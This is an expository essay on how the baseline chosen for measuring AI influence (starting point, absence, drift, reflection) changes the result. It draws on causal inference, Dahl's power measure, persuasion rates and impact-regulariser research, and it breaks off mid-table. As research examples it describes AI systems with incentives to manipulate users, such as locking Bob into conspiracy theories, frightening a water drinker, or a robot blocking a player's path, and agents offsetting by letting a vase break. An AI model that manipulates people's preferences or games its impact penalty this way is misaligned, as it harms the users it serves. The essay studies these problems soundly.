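# The baseline problem in measuring influence over what people want and believe

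## What a measure of influence compares

Influence on a person is the difference between what that person wants or believes and what they would want or believe in some other stated situation, called the *baseline*. The term implies no blame. A good teacher, a newspaper and a fraudster all have influence, and so does an AI system that someone talks to every day. Political theorists, psychologists and AI researchers all have reasons to measure influence, and they all face the same initial difficulty, because nobody can measure a difference without specifying the two things being compared. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, hold that anyone who claims an AI system influenced a person must first answer the question "relative to what?"

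### One side of the comparison is always missing

The difficulty is a special case of a problem about causes in general. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, argued that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even if the other cause is only the absence of the first. Take a person $u$, a treatment $t$ and an alternative $c$. If $Y_t(u)$ is how the person would respond after $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ how the same person would respond after $c$, then the effect of $t$ on that person, relative to $c$, is

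$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

Holland's example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then sits a test. The school can find out how this child scores after the new programme or after the standard one, but never both. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The problem is easy to overlook when someone flicks a light switch, because we assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark and so treat the dark room and the lit one as the two outcomes. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, flicking the switch would prove very little. People's opinions also tend to change by themselves, so comparing them before and after an attempt at influence has the same weakness.

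Experimenters partly get round the problem by measuring an average effect instead of the effect on each person. They randomly assign some people to $t$ and others to $c$, then subtract one group's average from the other's. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) applies this method to opinions on British politics. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a language model instructed to persuade them. The persuasive effect is the treated group's average opinion afterwards minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This doesn't show how much any one participant was influenced. An effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12, or that half the group moved by 24 and the other half didn't move.

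The control group is also a baseline that researchers choose. In the experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), control participants also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics, so the estimates exclude any effect of simply chatting with an AI. The analysis also adjusts for how strongly each participant supported the cause beforehand. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compares a chatbot with a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. There was almost no difference on a yes/no measure of support, and the advertisements were slightly more persuasive on a finer scale. Because this result compares two kinds of persuasion, it doesn't show that the chatbot left opinions unchanged.

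Computer programs are the exception, because a researcher can run them again. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures a document's influence on a language model by sampling the model's answers with several documents provided, then removing that document and sampling again with everything else held fixed. By this definition, a document has no influence if it argues for an answer the model would have given anyway, or if it provokes the model into an answer other than the one the document supports. Whether the answer is correct doesn't matter. A single rerun is not enough, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the researcher compares the distribution of answers with the document to the distribution without it.

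### The general form of the measure

The same holds for people. Write $\theta_t$ for the wants or beliefs under study at time $t$. Let $P_{\text{actual}}(\theta_t)$ be the probability distribution over them given what the influencer actually does, and $P_{\text{base}}(\theta_t)$ the distribution under the baseline. A measure of influence then has the form

$$\text{Influence}_t = d\big(P_{\text{actual}}(\theta_t),\ P_{\text{base}}(\theta_t)\big),$$

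where $d$ is a distance: a rule that gives zero when the two distributions are identical and a larger number the further apart they lie. The formula needs distributions because a year of conversations could have gone many ways, and because nobody knows the baseline exactly.

Researchers fill in the blanks differently. In the 2024 work Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ cover preferences, beliefs and emotions together, and they use no distance at all: a system influences a person if its presence makes the distribution over how $\theta$ develops differ in any way from what it would have been had the system done nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want to put a ceiling on influence and therefore need a size. They take the expected state of the person under each course of events and measure the distance between the two:

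$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\theta_t]\big).$$

They cap this gap at every moment and also cap its sum over time, so a 12-point gap that lasts six months counts six times as much as one that closes after a month. A measure based on expected values can miss influence. Suppose a system's early conversations move a person 20 points up or 20 points down with equal probability. The person's expected state doesn't change, so $\Delta_\theta$ is zero, even though the person moves 20 points either way. The yes/no definition detects this influence but doesn't measure its size.

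One must also choose how to measure the distance between the two sets of preferences. Kanwal and Tran suggest ordinary geometric distance where preferences are lists of numbers, and the Jensen–Shannon or Wasserstein distance (two standard ways of comparing probability distributions) where they are probabilities. If nobody can observe the preferences, one can compare people's choices instead. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a different measure for programs that pick which posts or videos a user sees. They add up how much more the items the user chooses are worth to the user under the preferences the program produced than under the baseline preferences. A change in taste doesn't count on this measure unless it changes the value of something the user picks.

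Most of the disagreement, though, is about the baseline itself, for which there are four main candidates.

- The *starting-point baseline* is what the person wanted or believed before the influence began.
- The *absence baseline* is what the person would want or believe if the influencer had not acted or had not been there.
- The *drift baseline* is how the person's views would have changed over the same period with ordinary exposure but without steering.
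- The *reflection baseline* is what the person would want or believe if informed, reasoning well and free of pressure.

Other baselines are possible. Kanwal and Tran point out that the right comparison for an AI system that teaches may be a human tutor.

### An invented example: one year with an assistant

The following case is invented. In January, a person's support for a policy is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The person uses an AI assistant for the next twelve months, and support rises to 62. Without the assistant, it would have risen to 50. With an assistant that answered questions but did not steer, it would have risen to 58. If the person had thought the matter through under ideal conditions, it would have risen to 70.

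| Baseline | Support under the baseline | Actual support (62) minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | +22 |
| Absence | 50 | +12 |
| Drift | 58 | +4 |
| Reflection | 70 | −8 |

So the same year, with the same assistant and person, counts as a push of 22, 12 or 4 points, or as a shortfall of 8. These figures don't contradict one another, because each is measured from a different baseline. Of the 22-point rise, 10 points would have happened without any assistant, 8 come from having an assistant at all, and 4 come from its steering. A critic who says "22 points" and a company that says "4 points" may agree on all the facts.

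A survey could record only the 40 and the 62. The example stipulates the other numbers, but a real study would have to estimate the 50 and the 58 from other people, with the difficulties Holland describes. The 70 is for a person who may never exist because, as Carroll and colleagues concede in their 2024 discussion, people may not be able to reach the states of mind they aspire to in practice.

The precision of the measurement also matters. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recommends recording how far people move towards or away from an AI's stance, because yes/no outcomes miss much of the influence. Suppose a study of the invented year recorded only whether the person favoured the policy, counting anything above 50 as a yes. It would show that the assistant turned a no into a yes when compared with the starting point or with no assistant. But it would show no difference from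 the non-steering assistant, because 58 and 62 both count as a yes, so it would miss the 4 points of steering. The minus sign in the last row matters for a similar reason, since a plain distance of 8 would not show whether the person had overshot the ideal or fallen short of it.

### Size, benefit and means

None of the four figures shows whether the year was good for the person or whether the assistant behaved acceptably. How much an influencer changed someone, whether the change was good for them, and whether the means were acceptable are separate questions, though people often confuse them, especially when they talk about "manipulation".

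Judging whether a change was good for someone also requires a comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out a prominent account of harm, on which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had nobody taken it. The formal version compares the expected outcome of a decision with that of a default decision. Like the measure of influence, this account needs a baseline, but it also needs a scale of better and worse. On the invented numbers, if the person ought to end up at 70, the assistant did some good, because it left the person 8 points short instead of 20. Someone who thinks that people do best when left to find their own way will judge the same 12-point push differently.

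The verdict on a change in preferences can also depend on who judges it. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its makers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. Alice ends up content with her fast food, an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the request. The earlier and later Alice can agree on how far her preferences moved and still disagree about whether the change was good.

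The measure also doesn't show how the influence was achieved. Suppose the assistant in the invented year got its 4 points of steering by making up a statistic. The figures in the table would stay the same, but the conduct would be objectionable even if the person were better off for it. An honest tutor may move a student by 30 points with sound evidence, and nobody would have reason to complain.

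A single rule in the EU AI Act combines all three questions. The Act's *Chapter II* prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques (the means) to distort people's behaviour, so that they take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken" (the change), in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm (the effect on someone's good). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The word "otherwise" implies a baseline, most likely a world without the technique, though it could also mean a world without the system. In the invented example, those two worlds are 8 points apart.

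### Beliefs, preferences and the dilemma

A person's support for a policy depends on what they expect it to do and how much they care about the results. The first is a belief, which one can check against the facts. If somebody becomes convinced that a road toll will halve the traffic, traffic counts after the toll starts will show whether they were right, whoever convinced them. There is no agreed standard for checking the second, a preference. If the same person stops caring about quiet streets and starts caring about cheap parking, no measurement of the streets will show that they made a mistake. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because a belief is supposed to change to match the world, while a desire moves people to change the world to match it.

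Kanwal and Tran accordingly limit how far preferences may depart from a baseline, but for the beliefs that feed into preferences they require that error, measured against the evidence, should not be expected to grow. Where the belief is a forecast, they propose measuring error with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened. They apply the rule only to factual error, not moral disagreement, and admit that judgements about factual error can be uncertain. A researcher can check a belief against the facts to see whether it became more accurate, which bears on whether the change was a good one. But measuring how much of the change the influencer caused requires a baseline, as it does for preferences, because the person might have learned the truth from someone else in the same period.

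Beliefs and preferences are also hard to separate, because what people want depends partly on what they think is true. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting those theories changes what the students want. But factual beliefs don't fully determine preferences, since two people can agree on everything a policy will do and still disagree about whether to have it.

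Choosing a baseline thus poses a dilemma, which Steven Lukes's theory of power also faces. A baseline taken from the world, such as a person's earlier views or the views they would have formed without the influencer, already contains influence from other sources. The alternative is to use an ideal, such as what the person would want after perfect reflection, but defining that ideal requires a value judgement.

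In the invented year, the 40 results from everything the person had read and heard by January, and the 50 adds another twelve months of the same. The 70 depends on somebody's account of which information and reasoning count as ideal. The 58 has some of both problems, since it includes a year of ordinary exposure and depends on a view of what it means for an assistant not to steer. Researchers who build formal measures acknowledge both problems. Kanwal and Tran say that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where a person's existing course already reflects discrimination, addiction or violence. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that judging a system by one privileged set of preferences "requires normative choice".

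## Absence of the influencer as the baseline

The absence baseline is what a person would want or believe if the influencer had not acted. It is appealing because finding it is a question about causes, which can be answered without a view about what anyone ought to want. It also keeps the influencer from getting credit or blame for changes that would have happened anyway, which account for 10 of the 22 points in the invented year. A randomised control group can supply this baseline, at least as an average, without any theory of how persuasion works, whereas nobody can run such an experiment on the views people would hold after ideal reflection.

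### Power as a difference between two probabilities

Political scientists used this comparison to define power long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl (1957) imagines standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would call this power, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A police officer who gets drivers to turn at a junction where they normally go straight does have power over them. Dahl concludes that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

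To turn this into a number, let $p_1$ be the probability that B does $x$ if A performs some act $w$, and $p_2$ the probability that B does $x$ if A doesn't perform it. The amount of A's power is

$$M = p_1 - p_2.$$

If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after the President appeals for an increase on television, and with probability 0.1 otherwise, then $M$ is 0.3. In Dahl's other example, a student named Jones has a probability of about 0.01 of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it, the probability stays at 0.01, so the professor has no power over Jones's holiday reading by that means. If the professor threatens to fail him, the probability rises to 0.99, and $M$ is 0.98.

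$M$ can also be negative. Dahl describes a father who asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn. The son always goes swimming when asked, though he would otherwise have stayed at home. Dahl calls the father's power negative, and the father's intention to keep his son at home does not affect the measure.

This formula doesn't necessarily measure a causal effect. Presidents may appeal for a tax rise when the Senate is already moving towards one, in which case $p_1$ would exceed $p_2$ even if nobody in the Senate watched the broadcast. Dahl deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of cause, but in the Jones example he assumes that nothing else relevant in the student's surroundings has changed. An experimenter can use random assignment in place of that assumption and treat $M$ as an effect, which a historian of the Senate usually can't do.

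Dahl's $p_2$ removes the influencer's act but not the influencer. Drivers will probably slow down for a police officer standing in a junction even if the officer gives no orders. "Absence" can mean that the influencer did nothing in particular or that there was no influencer, and the measured influence may differ between the two. In the invented example, the assistant's availability to answer questions accounted for 8 points by itself.

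### Inaction as a policy

Carroll and colleagues adapt the idea to AI systems that deal with a person repeatedly. In their field a *policy* is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation. They assume that there is an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ (for "no operation"), under which the system always does nothing. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of the person's states of mind over $H$ steps. The probability distribution over such sequences under the inaction policy, $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$, is what they call the *natural reward evolution*. The word "reward" is there because they represent each state of mind by a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person values them. In this notation, their yes/no definition counts a policy $\pi$ as influencing the person if

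$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Because the definition compares whole sequences, it covers influence that later disappears. If an assistant talks someone into a view in April and out of it by December, it has influenced them, even though they end the year with the view they would have held anyway.

The same comparison also defines an incentive to influence. A training objective creates one if every policy that is optimal under that objective influences the person. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system can either show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would rather not see them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's scores over more than two steps will therefore always show him conspiracy theories.

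"Natural" here means only "in the absence of this system". Bob's natural views may be heavily influenced by his friends, broadcasters and other companies' algorithms, and they needn't be healthy or authentic. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe a situation in which the influence looks desirable. When they required a system to leave natural evolution exactly as it was, doing nothing was the only acceptable policy in most of their examples.

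### The persuasion rate

Dahl's $M$ has a ceiling. If 95% of people would do something anyway, the best persuader in the world can't score more than 0.05. Economists often correct for this with the *persuasion rate*, which Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan proposed in 2007. It estimates the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already convinced. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, use it to compare studies of advertising, election campaigns and fundraising. The formula is

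$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0},$$

where $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treated and control groups who do what the persuader wants, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares who received the message, and $y_0$ is the share who would have done it with no message.

The formula follows from a simple model. Suppose a message reaches a random share $e$ of a group and converts a constant fraction $f$ of those it reaches who would not have acted anyway. The share who act is then $y = y_0 + e f (1 - y_0)$. Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's gives $y_T - y_C = (e_T - e_C) f (1 - y_0)$, and dividing by $(e_T - e_C)(1 - y_0)$ gives $f$, the persuasion rate (times 100 for a percentage). When researchers don't observe $y_0$, they use $y_C$ instead, which is reasonable if hardly anyone in the control group saw the message or if the effect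 is small.

Now take the numbers from the invented year, but as the shares of two large groups who support the policy, with everyone in the treated group exposed and nobody in the control group. If 62% of the treated group and 50% of the control group support it, the rate is

$$100 \times \frac{0.62 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 24\%.$$

If the control group instead uses an assistant that doesn't steer, and 58% of it supports the policy, the "message" is the steering alone and the rate is

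$$100 \times \frac{0.62 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The gap shrinks to a third, from 12 percentage points to 4, but the persuasion rate shrinks only to about two fifths, because the baseline is also in its denominator. With full exposure, the rate equals Dahl's $M$ divided by $1 - p_2$, which gives 33% for the President's appeal and 99% for the threat to Jones.

A high persuasion rate can accompany a very small change in behavior. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine leaflets that raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treated group received one, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. If only 5% had received one, the same increase would imply a rate of 100%, so a researcher who misjudges exposure can badly misjudge persuasion. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also expect the rate to vary with the quality of the message and people's prior beliefs, among other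 things.

*Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) shows that the measure, as researchers commonly use it, does not in general estimate the causal rate of persuasion for any subpopulation. One problem is that the 24% figure for the unconvinced in the invented example assumes that the assistant turned no supporters against the policy. If it turned 5 of the 50 existing supporters in every hundred people against the policy, it must have won over 17 of the other 50, or 34%, to reach 62. A survey would find the same 62% and 50% in either case.

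### When someone else fills the gap

Suppose that in the invented year a rival company offered a similar assistant, and the person would have used that one and reached 61 if the first had not existed. Removing only the first assistant gives an influence of 1 point, while removing every assistant gives 12. The rival can make the same calculation for its own customers, so both companies can truthfully report that their product shifts its users by about a point.

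Dahl rules out the possibility of another influencer stepping in by assuming that nothing else changes for Jones. Many persuasion trials rule it out by design, because a control participant who chats with an AI about recycling doesn't get a rival's sales pitch in place of the one being tested. Such a trial doesn't show what would happen to people's opinions if the company behind the tested pitch closed.

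Field experiments, like laboratory ones, can miss what would replace an absent influencer. If a newspaper cancels a thousand subscriptions at random, no competitor will move into town to serve those households, whereas one might if the paper shut down. To detect such a replacement, researchers would have to randomise whole towns or markets, or find places that an influencer left for unrelated reasons.

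Both figures are valid. A regulator deciding whether to close one company needs the 1-point figure, because the closure would change this person's support by only that much. A historian explaining why the person came to support the policy will want the 12-point figure. But "without the assistant" describes both comparisons, which differ in whether the rest of the world stays fixed or responds to the assistant's absence.

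### Two persuaders who would each have been enough

A related difficulty arises when both persuaders are actually present. Suppose a person's support would be 50 with no persuasion, and either A or B alone would raise it to 62. Both try, and it reaches 62. Without A, B would still have raised it to 62, so A's influence is zero, and by the same reasoning so is B's. Yet together they raised it by 12 points. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and Dahl's measure has the same problem. If a second professor had also threatened to fail Jones, the first professor's $M$ would be about zero.

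One remedy is to remove the persuaders one at a time, repeat this in every possible order, and average the drop in support from removing each persuader.

| Order of removal | Drop when A goes | Drop when B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0 | 12 |
| B first, then A | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

The two scores now add up to the full 12 points. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. For $n$ persuaders, let $v(S)$ be the person's support when only the persuaders in the set $S$ are active. Persuader $i$'s score is

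$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i)\big],$$

where $S_i$ is the set of persuaders who are still active just after $i$ goes. The method doesn't always split the total equally. If B alone could have raised support only to 56, removing A first would cost 6 points and then removing B another 6, while removing B first would cost nothing and then removing A would cost 12. A's average is 9 and B's is 3.

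Averaging also corrects the opposite error, overcounting. If A and B work only together, removing either one loses all 12 points, so their separate scores add up to 24, twice the actual change. Averaging again gives each a score of 6.

Averaging requires four experimental groups for two persuaders (neither, A only, B only, both) and 1,024 for ten. The scores also depend on which persuaders are included. Adding a third persuader who would also have been enough alone lowers A's score from 6 to 4, although A has done nothing differently. If that third persuader is really B under a second name, B's combined score is 8. A's score of 6 doesn't predict the effect of A leaving, since the person would still be at 62. The average divides a joint effect among the persuaders, so the ordinary absence baseline remains the right tool for predicting what happens if one of them leaves.

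### When people already depend on the system

The baseline so far has been a case where the influencer was never present. Removing an influencer later is different, because the removal is an intervention with its own effects. Suppose the person in the invented year stopped reading newspapers in March because the assistant summarised the news well enough. If the assistant were removed in December, they would have no news at all, at least for a while, whereas someone who had never had the assistant would still be reading newspapers.

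Researchers who study side effects have worked through a similar problem in simple simulations. They want AI agents (programs that choose actions) to complete a task without needless disruption to their surroundings. One method is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step, so that it receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s$ deviates from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three choices of baseline.

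- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be by now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the latest step, and only then done nothing.

The three baselines differ in a simulation where a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a drop and the agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off. A little later, the starting-state baseline is an intact vase on the belt, the inaction baseline is a broken vase, and the stepwise baseline is an intact vase off the belt, where the agent put it. If the penalty uses the inaction baseline, the agent has an incentive to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, and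 their agents did it under several of the measures of deviation they tried. None did it under the stepwise baseline, because that baseline penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it.

Using the starting state as the baseline causes no trouble in the vase example, but it does when other people are also changing the world. In another simulation, the belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Under two of the three measures of deviation, agents using the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

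Offsetting can also be a problem when the influence is over people. A tutor penalised for every way in which a student differs from an untutored one would do best to teach the student for the exam and then make them forget it all. But undoing one's effects is often right, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out. For example, an assistant that passed on a false rumour on Monday ought to correct it on Tuesday. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for this kind of offsetting as well as the harmful kind.

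The stepwise baseline also handles delayed effects badly. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the stepwise baseline already includes the breakage and the agent has no reason to close the door. Projecting the consequences forward would penalise the agent when it opens the door, but the penalty would apply whether or not it closed the door afterwards. If the baseline is inaction from the beginning, the door stays shut and the vase survives, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. The 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise baseline in most settings, but the 2020 paper recommended inaction from the beginning.

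An assistant might suggest in January that a person join a campaign's online forum, which then shifts the person's views for the rest of the year. If the baseline in December is what the person would believe had the assistant been silent for the past month, the forum counts as part of their ordinary life. Tracing the forum's effects back to the assistant requires a baseline in which the assistant had been silent since before January.

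If the influencer's absence starts today, we have to decide how long to watch what follows. *Low impact agency* (2023) discusses such a baseline, in which the agent never acts again, and notes that the window has to be long enough to include delayed effects. For the person who gave up newspapers, a week might show confusion, while a year might show a renewed subscription and opinions much like those of their neighbours.

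Sometimes doing nothing has such drastic effects that almost any action looks harmless by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but concede that it is hard to define one without reference to the task. A company whose users can't manage without its assistant could benefit from the same flaw, because its steering of those users may look mild compared with the disruption of shutting the assistant down.

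Designers can use a baseline other than silence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, favour comparing against a default policy that the designer trusts, if the designer can simulate its results well enough. Someone must still decide which policy to trust, and even random recommendations caused some drift in the preferences of the paper's simulated users.

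### Absence as a specification

Defenders of the absence baseline can accept nearly all of this. Krakovna and colleagues say that their baseline policy represents what happens by default, not a safe or effective course of action. Bad things may happen when the agent does nothing, but the agent didn't cause them, and the baseline is meant to separate them from the outcomes it did cause. Similarly, a doctor who compares a drug with no treatment isn't recommending no treatment. A world without the assistant may be full of propaganda, and one can subtract the propaganda's effects to measure the assistant's influence without approving of them.

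On this view, absence has to be well specified but not neutral. A specification would state what is missing (one message, the steering, the whole assistant or every assistant), from what date, for how long, and whether others may respond to the absence. Evidence could then disprove a claim such as "Compared with never having had this assistant, and with rivals free to take its place, the person's support rose by 1 point."

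This seems right as a defence of the measurement. Replacement and dependence produce different numbers because they involve different comparisons, and a full description distinguishes them. But the description doesn't settle which comparison to make. Krakovna and colleagues take the baseline policy as given and leave choosing it to future work, while Carroll and colleagues advise extra caution about influence wherever inaction is especially hard to define. A company that writes its own specification can report 1 point where its critics report 12, and neither will have said anything false. Critics who say that no baseline is neutral have a fair complaint about the choice of comparison, even if the arithmetic is sound.

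A specification also has to describe something researchers can observe. Once nearly everyone in a country uses an assistant, the few who don't are likely to differ from the rest in other ways, so they make a poor control group. Researchers can pay randomly chosen users to stop for a month, but this experiment measures what people think after giving up something they rely on, which may be quite different from what they would have thought if they had never started.

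## The person's own earlier or drifting views as the baseline

We can measure influence against a person's own views instead of against a world without the influencer. The person seems the best authority on whether an assistant has led them away from what they want, and nobody else has to decide which views are sensible. But people change, so we also have to choose which of their views to use. We could use the views they held before the influence began, the views they would have developed without steering, or their views afterwards, when they can say whether they are glad of the change.

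A person's views can also serve as the point from which a researcher measures how far the person moved, or as the standard by which a designer decides what an AI system should do for them. A researcher can measure a 22-point rise from someone's January views without believing that those views should take priority. The designer has to take a position, because the system must serve some set of preferences, and the person's January and December preferences may conflict.

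### The starting self

The starting-point baseline is the easiest to observe, since a researcher only has to ask people for their views before the influence begins. It works well for a half-hour conversation, because most people's views would otherwise have barely changed in that time. Over a year, a researcher who uses it will credit the influencer with changes that had other causes, such as 10 of the 22 points in the invented example, and over twenty years those changes would include the effects of growing up.

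One good reason to judge a system by what the person wanted at the start is that people sometimes ask others to hold them to their earlier wishes. In Carroll and colleagues' story of Alice and her diet, Alice tells the assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If she later asks for some and the assistant refuses, it is doing what she originally wanted. But Carroll and colleagues show that this standard can still give a system a reason to manipulate people, even though changing what they want later would seem to gain it nothing when its score always depends on what they wanted at the start.

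Their example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, first shows the standard working. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his former self. The unexposed Bob and the converted Bob give each exposure −100 and +100, as before, and each step without one 10 and −100. The totals over ten steps are:

| Who judges | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before any exposure | −1,000 | +100 |
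| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +1,000 | −1,000 |

A system that serves Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone, as most people would want. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, it will show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he loses interest in them, it will draw him back, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*, a term they adapt from debates about whether advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society. Asking Bob again every month may not help, because once locked in, he will keep saying that he wants to stay as he is. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient believed at the outset could encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

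Lock-in can also happen when the starting preferences are fine. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together, and players come to enjoy whichever job they do. Let $\theta$, from 0 to 1, be a player's taste for handling onions, and $1-\theta$ their taste for serving finished dishes. Each onion the player puts in a pot moves $\theta$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\theta)$, and each dish they serve halves it. A player who starts at 0 and wanders past the onions could drop one into a pot on the way back. They would lose almost nothing by doing so, and it would help the team's score somewhat. But that onion would raise $\theta$ to ½, and the player might then choose to spend more time on onions and less on serving, which is worse by the starting preferences. A robot that serves those preferences therefore has a reason to block the player's way.

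Derek's case, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the opposite problem. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't writing, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each step of that life −10. His starting preferences imply that the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. But doing so replaces the preferences the assistant is serving, because living as a poet makes Derek stop wanting to be one.

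In a second case, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. The result is perfect by his original standard, but he is now anxious and still short of his new target. He scores his situation at −5 by his new standard, down from −1 before the assistant intervened.

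One could reply that Derek accepted the risk, since he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and a friend who helped him try would not obviously have wronged him. Carroll and colleagues call the constant pushing undesirable but acknowledge that readers may object to such labels. Frightening the water drinker is harder to defend, because he never agreed to it. In either case, a system can have a strong incentive to change people's preferences even when it is scored only on their initial ones.

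### The self who would have developed without steering

The drift baseline is meant to avoid lock-in by allowing for changes the person would have gone through anyway. In their 2022 work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues proposed that designers list some preference changes they trust, called *safe shifts*, and look more closely at any recommender whose users change very differently. They used two safe shifts: no change at all, which is the same as the starting-point baseline and which they called very crude, and *natural preference shifts*.

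Carroll and colleagues first defined a user's natural preferences by imagining an "omniscient" user with full agency over how their own preferences develop. This user can directly access and take in all content, instead of choosing from a recommender's short and biased list. Since nobody can collect data from such a person, they adopted a definition they could compute, under which natural preferences are those the user would develop with a recommender that offers items at random.

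To write their measure of the difference as a formula, let $u_t$ be a list of numbers describing the user's tastes at step $t$, and $x_t$ a list describing the item the user picks. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up, written $x_t^\top u_t$, gives the item's value to the user. If $\pi$ is the recommender under study, the measure is

$$D\big(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}\big) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[x_t^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\Big],$$

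where $u_t^{\pi}$ are the tastes the user develops with $\pi$ and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ are the tastes under the safe shift. The items are the same in both terms, and only the tastes that value them differ.

Suppose a user's tastes for sport and politics become 0.2 and 0.9 with the recommender, but would have been 0.6 and 0.5 with a random feed. If the user picks an item purely about politics, it is worth 0.9 to them instead of 0.5, which adds 0.4 to $D$. An item purely about sport is worth 0.2 instead of 0.6, which subtracts 0.4. A user who picks one of each has a $D$ of zero, even though both tastes differ by 0.4 from what they would have been. Because $D$ can be zero or negative for two quite different sets of tastes, it is not strictly a distance, although Carroll and colleagues call it one.

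Designers can also use $D$ as a penalty in training. Write $r$ for engagement (the value of the chosen items by the user's actual tastes), $r_0$ for their value by the starting tastes and $r_n$ for their value by the natural ones. Subtracting the two penalties with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ gives

$$r - \lambda_1(r - r_0) - \lambda_2(r - r_n) = (1 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\,r + \lambda_1 r_0 + \lambda_2 r_n.$$

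A recommender trained with this penalty serves a mixture of three versions of the user: the user as they are, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues gave the three equal weight.

### The 2022 simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences well enough to check the results. Each simulated user's taste was a direction on a circle, and all of them started near 130°. At every step a user picked something from the feed, and their taste then moved towards directions that they expected the feed to satisfy more easily. The researchers made users near 80° and 270° choose less randomly, so that a recommender could earn more engagement by moving people there. They trained some recommenders to maximize engagement at the next step only and others, by reinforcement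 learning, to maximize it over the long run. These are the average total scores over 1,000 runs:

| Training | Engagement | By starting preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
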